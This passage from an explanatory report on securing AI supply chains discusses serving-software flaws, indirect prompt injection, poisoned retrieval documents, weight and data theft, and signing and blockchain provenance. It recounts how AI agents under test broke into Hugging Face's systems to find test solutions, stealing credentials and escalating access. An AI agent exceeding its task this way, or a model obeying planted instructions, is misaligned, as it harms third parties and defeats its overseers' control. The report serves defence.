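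In the meantime, a hospital could ask the model the same few hundred test questions every week and compare the answers. This would reveal many accidental changes, though probably not a backdoor. Running an open model in-house, as Saint-Luc does, prevents a provider from replacing the model without notice, but the hospital then has to maintain the packages that run it.

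## Deployment: serving software, live data and stolen models

A hospital that runs its own model also has to run a server, which takes in new material all day. Engineers can inspect a training dataset before they use it, but the server answers a doctor's question within seconds. It may also fetch documents to add to the question and give the model tools for searching records or sending messages. Logs of these conversations, including any hostile content, may later become training data.

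### Flaws in serving software

When LiteLLM runs as a gateway between applications and models, it holds an organisation's keys to outside AI services and controls what each user may do. Infosecurity Magazine's *Warning Over High-Risk Security Vulnerabilities in Widely Used LLM Gateway* describes two flaws that the security company Check Point made public on 13 October 2026. The first, a missing permission check, let anyone with an account change the gateway's configuration and, through that, run their own code on the server. The second let account holders redirect the gateway's outgoing requests, which included the keys, to a server of their choice.

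Requiring an account gives little protection in an organisation with a thousand users, because one stolen password is enough. Both flaws affect every version before 1.83.9. A hospital that had pinned an older version was safe from the malicious releases of March 2026 but remained vulnerable to these flaws until it upgraded.

The table lists them with three flaws in other widely used software. Ray spreads machine-learning work over many computers, llama.cpp runs models on ordinary hardware, and vLLM does the computing at Saint-Luc. The details come from TechRadar's *Security flaws found in top open source AI gateway*, SC Media's *Critical vulnerability in Ray framework allows remote code execution*, Faisal's *Critical llama.cpp Flaw Lets Attackers Run Code on AI Servers* (2026) and Ferris's *vLLM Patches Unauth Memory DoS in 0.25.0* (2026).

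| Software | Severity out of 10 | What the attacker needs | What the attacker can do | Fixed in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| llama.cpp | 9.8 | A connection to an optional component | Crash the server or run code | Build b12658 |
| Ray | 9.4 | A developer who opens a hostile web page | Run code | 2.52.0 |
| LiteLLM, permissions | 8.7 | Any account | Take over the gateway | 1.83.9 |
| LiteLLM, redirection | 5.3 | Any account | Steal keys to AI services | 1.83.9 |
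| vLLM | Not given | A connection to a server running one family of models | Use up the server's memory | 0.25.0 |

The redirection flaw's score seems low for an organisation that rents its models, because anyone who has the keys can run up charges on its account.

The Ray flaw is the only one of the five that these reports describe as under attack. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, said in August 2026 that attackers were exploiting it, and gave federal agencies three days to fix it. Ray tried to reject requests from web browsers by checking how the browser identified itself, but requests from Firefox and Safari could get past this check. If a developer opened a malicious page, or an ordinary page with a malicious advertisement, the attacker could send commands to the copy of Ray on the developer's computer.

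The newer flaw affects even users who followed the standard advice to keep Ray off the internet, because attackers can exploit it through a browser already inside the network. An older weakness lets anyone who can reach a Ray server run code on it. Ray's developers have long disputed that this is a flaw, because they tell users to run Ray only on trusted networks. Many users did not follow that advice. In November 2025 the security company Oligo Security described a campaign that used the older weakness to mine cryptocurrency, and counted over 230,000 Ray servers exposed to the internet.

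Other serving software is exposed on a similar scale. In January 2026 the security companies SentinelOne and Censys reported about 175,000 computers reachable from the internet that were running Ollama, a popular program for open models. A reachable server is not necessarily vulnerable, but its owner has little time to install a fix once a serious flaw becomes public.

Attackers have also exploited LiteLLM, using different flaws from those Check Point described. Capstone Technologies Group's *LiteLLM Gateway Flaws Let Attackers Deploy XMRig on AI Infrastructure* cites Microsoft researchers who found intruders installing a cryptocurrency miner on gateways and stealing keys.

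Very little of this is specific to AI. A missing permission check is one of the oldest mistakes in web software, and the remedy is to install updates promptly. But AI servers are unusually good targets, because they have expensive processors and often hold keys to many other services.

### Prompt injection and poisoned documents

An up-to-date server can still pass hostile text to the model. In indirect prompt injection, an attacker plants an instruction in a document, web page or email that the system will fetch later. The fetched text goes into the same input as the user's question, and nothing in that input reliably marks which sentences the model should follow. The user may never see the planted instruction.

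In this attack, as with a malicious package, an outsider supplies material that the system then acts on. At Saint-Luc, this material includes letters from other institutions in Brussels. Someone able to file a letter there could add an instruction for the model to describe the patient's kidneys as healthy.

The harm an instruction can do depends largely on the model's tools. Willison has argued that the dangerous combination is access to private data, exposure to untrusted text and a way to send information out. Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, had all three. In June 2025 the company Aim Security showed that a single email could make Copilot leak internal documents without the recipient clicking on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said no customers had been affected.

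Developers train their models to ignore such instructions, with partial success. In Anthropic's November 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4.5, a single injection attempt worked about one time in 20, but an attacker allowed ten attempts succeeded about a third of the time. An attacker who can send emails or publish pages can usually try more than ten times.

Separate filters and detectors have done worse than their developers hoped. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues attacked 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks (requests worded to get round a model's safety training). Most of these defences had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. The researchers adapted their attacks to each defence and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. A low published attack success rate is therefore weak evidence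 of security unless the testers knew the defence and tried hard to beat it.

Another approach limits the damage when the model is fooled, as it sometimes will be. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) describes one such system, called CaMeL. One model sees only the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. A second model reads the untrusted documents but has no tools. Ordinary software runs the program, tracks where each piece of data came from, and blocks any action that breaks a fixed rule, such as sending a patient's file to an address found in an outside letter.

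With these guarantees, CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks in a standard test of AI agents, compared with 84% for a system without the defence. That is a small loss for an agent that sends email or moves money. CaMeL would help the hospital less, because it controls actions and does not check whether a summary is true. A planted sentence could still make the second model write that the kidneys are healthy.

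An attacker can also mislead a model with a document that contains a false statement but no instruction. The document must resemble the expected question closely enough for the search to find it, and then support the wrong answer. In *PoisonedRAG* (2024), Zou, Geng and colleagues added five such texts per question to a collection of millions, and the models gave the attacker's chosen answer about 90% of the time. Those models are now old, and newer ones may be harder to mislead. But a search returns only a handful of documents, so five that support the same wrong answer can be all the model is given on the subject, however large the collection is.

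Restricting who can add documents is therefore probably more useful than enlarging the collection. Showing the doctor which document each statement came from also helps, although a busy doctor will not open every one.

### Copied weights, imitated models and recovered training data

Attackers can also steal from a deployed system. To copy a model's weights, a thief needs access to the storage that holds them, whether through a break-in, a stolen credential or a job at the company. The thief can then run or retrain the whole model without the owner's restrictions. The files are large. At two bytes per parameter, Saint-Luc's 235-billion-parameter model takes up about 470 gigabytes. Limits on outgoing traffic can therefore slow a theft or make it noticeable.

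A model can be copied without a break-in. After a model made by the French company Mistral appeared online in January 2024, the company's chief executive said that an employee of an early customer had leaked it. The hospital has less to lose than Mistral, because anyone can download the base model it uses. A thief would gain the fine-tuning, and with it perhaps fragments of patient records.

An attacker with only an account can imitate a model by asking it many questions and training another model on the answers. This is usually called model extraction or distillation, and it copies some of the original's skills but not its weights. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of doing this to Claude, with over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic competes with all three,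 and outsiders cannot check its logs or tell how much the answers helped. Limiting each account's use is a weak defence against an attacker with thousands of accounts.

In a few cases, a model's answers have revealed actual weights. A model's last layer turns an internal list of numbers into a much longer list of scores, one for every token in its vocabulary. Some providers let customers see part of these scores. With enough of them, an attacker can work out the length of the internal list and then, up to a simple mathematical transformation, the weights of the last layer. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues did this to two small OpenAI models for under $20 (*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, 2024). OpenAI and Google then restricted what their services return. The method recovers only the last layer, whereas stealing the file gives an attacker the whole model.

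Attackers can also recover training data through ordinary queries, because models memorise some of the text they learn from. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) recovered more than 10,000 passages word for word from ChatGPT with about $200 of queries, using a repetitive request that made the model drop its usual conversational style. OpenAI has since blocked that request, but this did not remove the memorised text from the model. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) recovered nearly all of the first Harry Potter novel from Claude 3.7 Sonnet after bypassing its safeguards, and most of it from Gemini 2.5 Pro without needing to bypass any.

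A model is much more likely to memorise text it sees repeatedly in training, such as a famous novel that occurs many times on the web. Some sentences about a patient could also be repeated often, because fine-tuning often goes over the same records several times and staff copy notes from one visit to the next. Removing duplicates before training reduces the risk, and so does removing names. Hospitals that train a model together face a further risk, since the updates they exchange can leak data before the model is finished.

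### The Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026

AI agents carried out the best-documented attack on a company in the middle of the AI supply chain. OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking ability, with some safeguards switched off, when they broke into Hugging Face to look for the solutions to the test. They ran code in Hugging Face's systems from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, before it knew whose agents they were, and OpenAI published a technical report in August.

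The agents got in through datasets. Hugging Face's servers open the datasets that users upload so that other people can preview the first rows without downloading anything. The agents published a dataset that pointed to files on the server itself, and the server returned the files' contents, including keys to Hugging Face's internal systems. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, the software checked which outside addresses a dataset could load from, but not local paths. The agents then hid code in a template in a dataset's configuration, and the server ran it. Malicious chat templates exploit much the same weakness, but this attack targeted the hub itself.

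Hugging Face's first notice described both routes as ways to run code, but according to OpenAI's more precise report, the first route only disclosed files.

The agents had already found 14 users' credentials in a public dataset on the hub, which gave them other people's accounts to work from. Once they could run code on one server, they gained administrator-level access to several of Hugging Face's clusters (groups of machines managed together) in less than 13 hours. OpenAI says they ran code on 41 dataset servers. Their biggest gain in access came from one shared credential, which noze says had full administrator rights because of a configuration error.

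Forlini (2026) reports in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* that most of the roughly 17,600 actions Hugging Face recovered from the attack failed. A human intruder might have given up. In passages reposted in skybrian-links' *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, Hugging Face says that a capable person could have found the same flaws, but the agents could test far more paths and replace failed ones far faster.

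Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), quoted at length in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), reports that the agents accessed five datasets of customer content, all apparently connected with the test. The agents also downloaded four private code repositories and collected credentials for the company's cloud accounts, private network and messaging system. Thomas Wolf, a co-founder, later said that no critical data had been stolen, according to ETN's *Hugging Face joutui torjumaan tekoälyhyökkäystä avoimella kielimallilla*. That description understates the theft unless "critical" refers only to customers' data.

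Hugging Face found no evidence that the agents had tampered with public models, datasets or web applications on its hub. It also compared the hashes of its published software with the expected values, and noze reports that they all matched.

However, the agents could make changes. OpenAI reports that they modified a private code repository, proposed a change to Hugging Face's software and got its automated build system to run some of their code. The proposed change never became part of any release. They also wrote to public dataset repositories, which they used to pass commands and store stolen data. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* rightly warns that "no unauthorized package shipped" does not mean the agents had no write access.

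There is no sign that any user received an altered model, but that assurance comes from the two companies involved. OpenAI says the security company CrowdStrike validated key findings of its investigation. Hugging Face also brought in outside specialists, but noze found no independent forensic report from its side.

Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with rented models, but their safeguards blocked requests containing the attackers' commands. It switched to GLM-5.2, an open model it could run on its own machines, which also meant it didn't have to send the stolen credentials to another company. It advises other companies to have such a model vetted and ready before an incident.

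Hugging Face closed both routes through the dataset software, rebuilt the compromised machines and replaced the affected credentials. It tightened the rules on what may run in its clusters and blocked programs there from reaching the cloud service that issues machine credentials, which the agents had used to move from one system to the next. Its monitoring had produced warnings during the attack, which took place largely over a weekend, but according to noze nothing had combined them into a clear alarm. A serious alert now reaches a member of staff within minutes on any day of the week.

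## Hashes, signatures and bills of materials

When Hugging Face checked its published software after the July attack, it compared hashes. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short number. The most common hash function, SHA-256, produces a 32-byte number. Changing a single bit of the file gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows how to make two files with the same SHA-256 hash. Anyone who has the correct hash can therefore detect any change to the file.

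A hash check only works if the user has the correct hash. If the hash is on the same web page as the download, an attacker who can replace the file can usually replace the hash too. A digital signature makes this much harder. The publisher signs the file's hash with a private key, and anyone can use the matching public key to check that the signature belongs to that hash and was made with the private key. An attacker who changes the file can compute its new hash but can't sign it without the private key.

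### Merkle trees

Checking one record against a single hash of a whole dataset requires all the other records. A Merkle tree avoids this. The software hashes every record, joins the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats this until one hash, called the root, remains.

Suppose a dataset has eight records and its publisher has signed the root. To prove that record 3 belongs to the dataset, the publisher supplies three hashes: the hash of record 4, the hash covering records 1 and 2, and the hash covering records 5 to 8. The user hashes record 3, combines the result with each of the three in turn, and should arrive at the signed root. Each doubling of the dataset adds one hash to the proof, so a proof for one record among a billion needs 30 hashes (2³⁰ is about 1.07 billion). At 32 bytes per hash, that is 960 bytes.

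*Poisoned Acoustics* (2026) proposes a Merkle tree to protect a set of labelled sound recordings. Each record's hash covers its identifier, its label and its files, so changing one label changes the tree's root. The training program checks the root before loading any data and stops if the root does not match. This would catch an insider who edits labels in storage, but not an annotator who entered a wrong label before anyone computed the root.

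### Signing a model

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, offers a free tool for signing models. Staff at Google, NVIDIA and HiddenLayer announced its first full version in April 2025, in *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*. The tool lists the files in a model's folder with their hashes and signs the list, as Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025) explain in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*. So one signature can cover the weights, the configuration files and the chat template.

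The signer is normally the developer, either a person or the automated system that trains or releases the model. Developers can use a permanent private key, but anyone who steals it can sign malware with it. By default, the tool uses Sigstore, a free service that avoids permanent keys. Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues (2025) describe the procedure in *Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem*. The signer logs in through a provider such as Google or Microsoft, which confirms who they are. The tool creates a new pair of keys, and Sigstore issues a certificate that links the public key to the signer's identity and expires after about ten minutes. Once the tool has signed the list of hashes, nobody needs the private key again.

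The tool then sends the signature, certificate and hash to Rekor, Sigstore's transparency log. This is a public list whose operator can add entries, but others can detect any change to old ones. The log is itself a Merkle tree, and Rekor returns the hashes that prove the new entry is in it. The developer publishes this proof with the model, signature and certificate.

To verify the download, the hospital's engineers specify whose signature they expect. The tool checks the certificate, the signature and the proof from the log, then hashes the downloaded files and compares the hashes with the signed list. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) recommends running these checks straight after the download and again just before loading the model, because someone could alter the files on the hospital's disk.

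Hashing and signing take little time for most models. Meiklejohn and colleagues hashed and signed the 30 gigabytes of Llama-3.1-8B in 1.5 seconds on a large server. The largest model they tried, the 2.3-terabyte Llama-3.1-405B, took 32 minutes, mainly because it did not fit in the server's memory. During verification, hashing takes about as long as it does for signing, and everything else takes only a few milliseconds.

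The log makes it hard to secretly give one target a special version of a model, because anyone can see that a second signature exists. It works like the public logs of website certificates, which grew out of a break-in at the certificate company DigiNotar in 2011. An insider with the right access can still sign a model, and the company will find out only if someone there watches the log for signatures in its name. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* therefore overstates the protection when it claims that monitoring the log means a rogue insider "cannot release new models as if they are signed by the company".

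### Limits of a model signature

A valid signature shows that someone in control of the named account released the files and that nobody has changed them since. CoSAI points out that this removes the need to trust the hub that distributes the model. After the July attack, users had to rely largely on Hugging Face's assurance that the agents had not tampered with any public models. They could have checked a signed model themselves.

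A signature would not have helped someone who mistook Open-OSS for OpenAI, since Open-OSS could have signed its fake Privacy Filter under its own name. The user has to know whose signature to expect. Meiklejohn and colleagues suggest that hubs could confirm signers' identities, which would make signing almost effortless. But a thief who took over a developer's hub account could then probably sign models as well as upload them.

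Some publishers sign only the weights. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack that works through templates and other files that the signature doesn't cover. Signing the complete release and checking it when the model runs would prevent the attack, but the paper reports that open hubs rarely do this.

Most models have no signature. Meiklejohn and colleagues cite studies from 2023 and 2024 in which fewer than 2% of the models on Hugging Face used the hub's own signing feature, which requires developers to manage their keys. PyPI dropped a similar feature, partly because few people used it and partly because many of the signatures could not be verified. NVIDIA is the main exception. According to CoSAI, it has signed every model it publishes in its own catalogue since March 2025.

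Even NVIDIA's signatures protect only the users who check them. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) found that checking signatures when a server downloads a model "remains manual". Sigstore has an add-on that runs the check before a model starts, though operators have to mark the programs it should cover. Automatic checking would probably help more than asking engineers to remember, since Nguyen and colleagues found no provenance checks in the code patterns they studied.

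### Converted copies

To fit a model on an ordinary computer, many people download a quantized copy, in which each weight is stored in fewer bits, often about four instead of 16. The copy has a different hash from the files the developer signed, so the developer's signature doesn't apply to it. Whoever made the copy can sign it, which identifies who converted the model but doesn't prove that they did so honestly.

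Reproducible builds solve this problem for much ordinary software. Debian, a version of Linux, tests its packages by building each one twice under deliberately varied conditions, and the two results are identical for over 96% of them. That makes it practical to check a published package by rebuilding it. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, asked whether the same was possible for models in GGUF format. They examined 198 of the 200 most popular GGUF repositories on Hugging Face and found none with enough information to repeat the conversion under known conditions. The original weights and any calibration data were available for 148 of them, and 19 gave the version of the conversion software. None recorded the compiler settings or the type of processor.

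The result of zero is partly due to the method, because GGUF has no standard place to record these details. Liu and Tsai also tried to rebuild eight files from four of the repositories. They reproduced one using only the published information, and seven on an ordinary Intel-type processor after adding two missing details: how many bits the publisher had used for each part of the model, and a compiler setting that determines whether the processor rounds once or twice when it multiplies two numbers and adds a third. A different rounding can change the scale chosen for a whole block of weights.

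Publishers could fix most of this with little effect on the model's quality. Turning off the combined rounding made the results identical on the two types of computer in the main test and raised the model's perplexity by 0.06%, which is within the margin of error. Publishers would also have to release their calibration file, which records which weights matter most, because Liu and Tsai could not reproduce one exactly even from the same text.

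Rebuilding would then expose tampering during conversion. If the developer had designed the original weights so that a backdoor appeared only after quantization, rebuilding would not expose it, because a conversion without tampering would produce the same backdoor.

### Build attestations and bills of materials

Besides listing hashes, an attestation for software can state which build service made a package and from which version of the source code. in-toto is a standard format for such signed statements, and SLSA defines levels for how far a user can rely on them. At the first level, a record of the build exists. At the second, a hosted build service creates and signs the record. The third also requires the service to keep builds separate from each other and to keep the signing key away from the programs that run during a build.

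A user can reject any package that lacks an attestation from the expected build service. Attackers uploaded the LiteLLM releases of March 2026 directly, so this check would have stopped them if LiteLLM had published attestations and users had verified them. It would probably not have stopped the October release, which came from LiteLLM's own pipeline.

CoSAI also wants developers to sign claims about a model's properties, such as its score on a test. Users would decide whose claims to believe and trust a signer less after a false one. This is sensible for claims that somebody can check, but a false claim about secret training data might never be discovered.

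A bill of materials lists everything in a system. The two main formats, CycloneDX and SPDX, began with software and now have fields for models and datasets. The list is most useful when something goes wrong. A hospital with complete lists could have searched them for LiteLLM 1.82.7 on the day of the attack, and could search them for a dataset later found to be poisoned. But the list depends on the supplier's knowledge and honesty. Even a signed list can leave out a dataset, because the signature only shows who wrote the list.

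It is unclear how many suppliers provide bills of materials for AI. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2025) described them as "emerging". Much of the information they need is missing. *modelDNA* (2026) cites a finding that over 60% of the models on Hugging Face have no record of which model they came from. It proposes inferring a model's ancestry from samples of its weights, which requires reading about 100 to 300 megabytes of a seven-billion-parameter model. This could reveal an undeclared base model but not the data used in fine-tuning.

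### Evidence about training

Attestations are weakest for the claim users most need to verify, that a model was produced from the stated code and data. A developer can sign that claim, but nobody can confirm it by repeating the training, because two runs with the same code and data give different weights.

Cesarano and Monperrus illustrate the problem with an attacker who breaks into a training cluster and produces a backdoored model. The cluster still signs its usual attestation, and repeating the training elsewhere would not expose the tampering. They conclude that SLSA and in-toto only "relocate" the gap, because the user now has to trust whoever signed the attestation. Model signing, as Google (2025) describes it, similarly guarantees a trustworthy model only if nobody has compromised the training infrastructure.

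Meiklejohn and colleagues propose that developers commit to a dataset by publishing a short value that works like a Merkle root but hides the data. A developer could later prove that a record was or was not in the dataset without revealing anything else about the dataset. This would help someone who found a poisoned document and wanted to know who had trained on it, although a slightly different copy would count as a different record. The commitment would not prove that the developer had used this dataset and no other. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) lists efficiently linking the data to the finished model as an open problem.

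Proofs of training are meant to link a model's weights to the data it was trained on. In one approach, the developer keeps a detailed record of the training run and gives it to a verifier, who checks that the stated data could have produced the weights. The verifier needs the entire training dataset, so few companies would agree to this, and a hospital could not share patient records this way.

Zero-knowledge proofs avoid the disclosure by letting a developer prove that a computation was correct without showing its inputs, but generating them takes an enormous amount of computation. In *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (2024), Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues needed about 15 minutes to prove one training step of an image model with ten million parameters. At that rate, 100,000 steps would take almost three years, and language models are often hundreds or thousands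 of times larger. Checking the proof takes about 130 milliseconds. Meiklejohn and colleagues found no system for large models that was practical for both the developer generating the proof and the person checking it.

Attested hardware is closer to practical use. Some processors can run a program in a protected area and sign a statement of which program they ran and on what input. The slowdown can be small on one graphics processor, but large models need many, which have to encrypt everything they send each other. Lee, Wang and colleagues found in *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* (2025) that with four protected processors, each training step took eight times as long on average and almost 42 times as long in the worst case. NVIDIA's newer chips encrypt this traffic in hardware, which should make the slowdown much smaller.

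The machine's owner has the best opportunity to cheat. In October 2025, *TEE.fail* showed that a device costing under $1,000, attached to a server's memory, could extract the keys that certain Intel processors use to sign attestations, and anyone with those keys can sign false ones. Attestation is therefore more reliable against an outside intruder than against a dishonest developer. It also would not reveal poisoned data, because it would correctly record that the model was trained on the poisoned dataset.

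In the meantime, Cesarano and Monperrus suggest that developers make every step except training repeatable, so that others can check those steps by comparing hashes and users have to take less on trust. They count quantization among the repeatable steps. Liu and Tsai's results show that quantization is repeatable only if publishers record or standardise the conditions, which seems achievable.

They also suggest repeating the training and checking whether the new weights fall within the normal range of variation. Liu and Tsai found that even in quantization, where honest copies differ only slightly, an attacker could hide random changes to about 0.2% of the weights among the normal differences, and their test completely missed a targeted change to one part of the model. Repeated training runs vary far more, which presumably gives an attacker more room to hide changes.

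### Official guidance and the EU AI Act

The Australian Signals Directorate published its supply chain guidance in October 2025, and New Zealand's NCSC and other agencies issued a version in March 2026. The guidance tells organisations to use trusted sources, verify data and models with checksums or signatures, and keep a bill of materials for their software. It also warns that these checks cannot reveal changes made before publication, and says that better records of a dataset's whole history should help reveal them.

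NSA's joint guidance on AI data security, from May 2025, focuses on such records. It recommends signing revisions to the data, keeping a signed, append-only record of every change, and using signatures that a future quantum computer could not forge. Quantum resistance seems a lower priority for most hospitals than having any signatures at all.

The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) sets out three levels for organisations that sign models. At the first level, they sign each model as a single object. At the second, they link a model's signature to those of the models and data it came from. A hospital that fine-tunes a signed base model, for example, would sign the result and refer to the original. The third level adds detailed attestations and automatic rules for accepting models, which could forbid pickle files even from a trusted signer. CoSAI had earlier recommended signing the checkpoints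 saved during training and verifying them before reuse, which would make it harder for an insider to swap one for an altered copy.

All of this is voluntary, but Article 15 of the EU's AI Act is binding. It requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of cybersecurity, including, where appropriate, measures to prevent, detect and respond to the poisoning of training data and pretrained components. It does not prescribe signatures, attestations or bills of materials, so providers have to decide, with help from technical standards, which measures are enough.

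The duty was due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed it, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. It will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as in hiring or education, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already need safety approval, such as many medical devices. The hospital's assistant may fall outside the high-risk rules if it only shortens notes. If it recommends treatment, it would probably count as a medical device and have until August 2028 to comply.

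## Blockchain records of data and model provenance

The operator of a transparency log such as Rekor can't alter old entries unnoticed, but it can refuse new ones or shut the log down. A blockchain avoids this by giving copies of the record to several parties, who have to agree on every addition. *Blockchain As a Platform For Artificial Intelligence (AI) Transparency* (2025) proposes using a blockchain to record who provided each dataset, when an AI system used it and any changes made, along with each model's versions and test results.

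### From a dataset to a ledger entry

*Attestream* (Oda, 2026) describes a system for companies that sell training data in instalments, such as daily sensor readings. The process would be the same for a hospital group buying laboratory data this way.

The seller keeps each instalment of data on its own server, computes its hash and submits only the hash to the ledger in a transaction, which is a signed request to add an entry. The computers that run the ledger check the signature, agree on the order of the waiting transactions and group them into a block with a timestamp. Each block contains the hash of the previous one, so changing an old entry would break every later link.

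When the hospital downloads the instalment, it signs the hash of the file it received. The seller records this signature in a second transaction, so neither side can later deny the delivery. After fine-tuning, the hospital registers the new model's hash with links to the delivery and to the model's previous version. If the hospital passes the model on, both it and the recipient sign another record. Anyone with access to the ledger can follow the links from a model back to its data.

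A smart contract enforces the rules. This is a program stored on the ledger, and every participating computer runs it on the same transactions and should get the same result. Oda's contract accepts a delivery record only with the customer's signature, and a model record only from the customer named in the delivery. It also stops supplying customers who don't use the data, because idle copies can leak. If *t*ⱼ is the time of the last delivery and *w* the period allowed for reporting a model trained on it, the contract permits a new delivery at time *t* if

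the customer reported a model by *t*ⱼ + *w*, or *t* ≤ *t*ⱼ + *w*.

So the customer must either have reported in time or still have time to report. But the contract controls only the ledger, so a seller could still email the file to a suspended customer. The rule works in practice only if the download server checks the ledger first.

### Public and permissioned ledgers

Anyone can read a public ledger, send it transactions and help run it. Ethereum is the best-known public ledger with smart contracts. Those who help run it put down a deposit that they can lose by breaking the rules, and users pay a fee for each transaction. A permissioned ledger admits only known members. Many permissioned ledgers use Hyperledger Fabric, a free software package.

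*BladeChain* (Hafez, Ouda and colleagues, 2026) uses Fabric for inspections of aircraft engine blades. An AI model looks for dents, scratches and other defects in a photograph. The photograph goes into separate file storage, and its hash goes on the ledger with the defects found and the model's name and version. A photograph is about 2 megabytes, and its ledger entry is about half a kilobyte. The network's four members are a manufacturer, an airline, a maintenance company and a regulator. Hafez and colleagues rejected public ledgers because aviation rules require participants with known identities, and because the fees and delays would bring no benefit.

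An entry counts only if computers belonging to at least three of the four members run the contract and sign the result. This safeguard is limited because the computers sign automatically when a transaction follows the contract's rules, and nobody at the airline or the regulator has to look at the photograph or the blade itself.

### What consensus adds to a signed log

With enough independent members, no single operator can rewrite the record or withhold it from the others. If one participant on Ethereum leaves a transaction out of a block, another can include it 12 seconds later. This protection is incomplete, and The Block's *Ethereum devs schedule Glamsterdam upgrade for Hoodi testnet on Dec. 15* (2026) reports that developers plan a further change to make valid transactions harder to exclude, though some want to drop that change and work on protection against quantum computers instead.

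In BladeChain's permissioned ledger, three separate servers put the transactions in order. The system keeps working if one of them crashes, but it isn't designed to handle a dishonest server, which could delay transactions or leave them out. Tolerating *f* dishonest servers generally takes 3*f* + 1 servers in total, so the four members could have tolerated one dishonest server if each had run a server with suitable software. Hafez and colleagues chose the simpler method because it is faster and easier to run.

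Consensus is worth this trouble when the parties are rivals and accept no common authority. For example, hospitals in several countries and the companies that buy their data might later disagree about who supplied a poisoned file. Each would have a reason to alter the record, and none would want another to keep it. For a developer publishing its own models, a blockchain adds little to a signed transparency log, since the developer decides what to register in either case. A hospital's internal records don't need a blockchain either, because an outside auditor who regularly received the latest Merkle root of the hospital's log could detect any rewriting. Even in aviation, a regulator that everyone already obeys could perhaps keep the log, although an international airline answers to several regulators.

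Oda's design supports a more modest use of blockchains. He points out that the doubly signed records could sit in an audited database, with a hash periodically placed on a public ledger. The signatures and links would be the same, but users would have to trust the auditor to keep the records available and the distribution server to apply the delivery rule. *Atlas* (2025) similarly builds a model provenance system on existing supply chain tools such as in-toto.

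### The cost of a billion records

Ethereum measures computing and storage in units called gas. Storing a new value the size of one hash costs 20,000 gas, according to Silva, Perez and colleagues (2025), in *EIP-8037*, a proposal to change Ethereum's prices. Each block has a gas limit, which the Ethereum Foundation's *protocol priorities update 2026* (2026) puts at 60 million, twice the earlier figure. For a dataset of a billion records with a separate hash for each:

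10⁹ × 20,000 = 2 × 10¹³ gas

2 × 10¹³ ÷ 60,000,000 ≈ 333,000 blocks

333,000 × 12 seconds ≈ 46 days

Nobody else could use Ethereum during those 46 days. At the prices Oda assumes ($4,000 per ether and a low fee), the hashes would cost $400 million. Useful records also need more than a bare hash. Each record in *SlideChain* (Manik, Islam and Wang, 2025) needed about 231,430 gas, which would stretch the 46 days to almost 18 months.

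Storage on Ethereum is about to become more expensive because the computers running the network have to keep stored values indefinitely. Under EIP-8037, the same value would cost 64 × 1,530 = 97,920 gas. Storing a billion such values would take 227 days at the present block gas limit, or 68 days if the limit rose to 200 million. They would take up about 60 gibibytes, half the current yearly growth in Ethereum's stored data. In late November 2026 the change was running only on test networks, and The Block reported no date for the main network.

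A publisher can avoid almost all of this cost by putting the billion hashes in a Merkle tree and registering only the root, which takes one transaction. Recording a dataset's hash, provider and timestamp with Oda's contract takes about 105,000 gas, or $2.11 at his prices. The same record would cost about two cents on a rollup, a cheaper network that processes transactions separately and posts the results to Ethereum.

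But the contract then has access only to the root, so it can't apply rules to individual records. The publisher also has to keep the tree, because nobody can prove that a record belongs to the dataset without the other hashes. If the publisher loses or withholds them, the root on the ledger is of little use. Cost is therefore a weak objection to using a blockchain for a very large dataset, but the ledger does little beyond storing the root.

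### Prototypes and their tests

The table compares three systems. BladeChain and SlideChain mostly record what models produced, and Attestream follows the datasets and models themselves.

| System | What it records | Where it ran | Scale and speed | Attacks its makers tried |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attestream | Datasets, deliveries and models | Local Ethereum test chain | 100 rounds of four records, 13 milliseconds a round | Forged consent, unregistered customers, simulated leaks |
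| BladeChain | AI inspections of engine blades | Four-member Fabric ledger on one computer | 4,075 operations, 26 a minute, 2.1 seconds to write each | Altered photographs, changes to old entries |
| SlideChain | Ideas that four AI models found in lecture slides | Local Ethereum test chain | 1,117 records, one a second | Altered records |

These speeds are a poor guide to what the technology can do. Hafez and colleagues ran the same work on an ordinary database and got 3,617 operations a minute, 140 times as many as on the blockchain. But 26 a minute is about what a program achieves if it sends one transaction at a time and waits two seconds for each answer. By default, Fabric waits up to two seconds to fill a block, so many users working at once would complete many more transactions a minute. SlideChain's rate of one a second probably arises because the test chain gives each block a timestamp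 at least one second later than the last.

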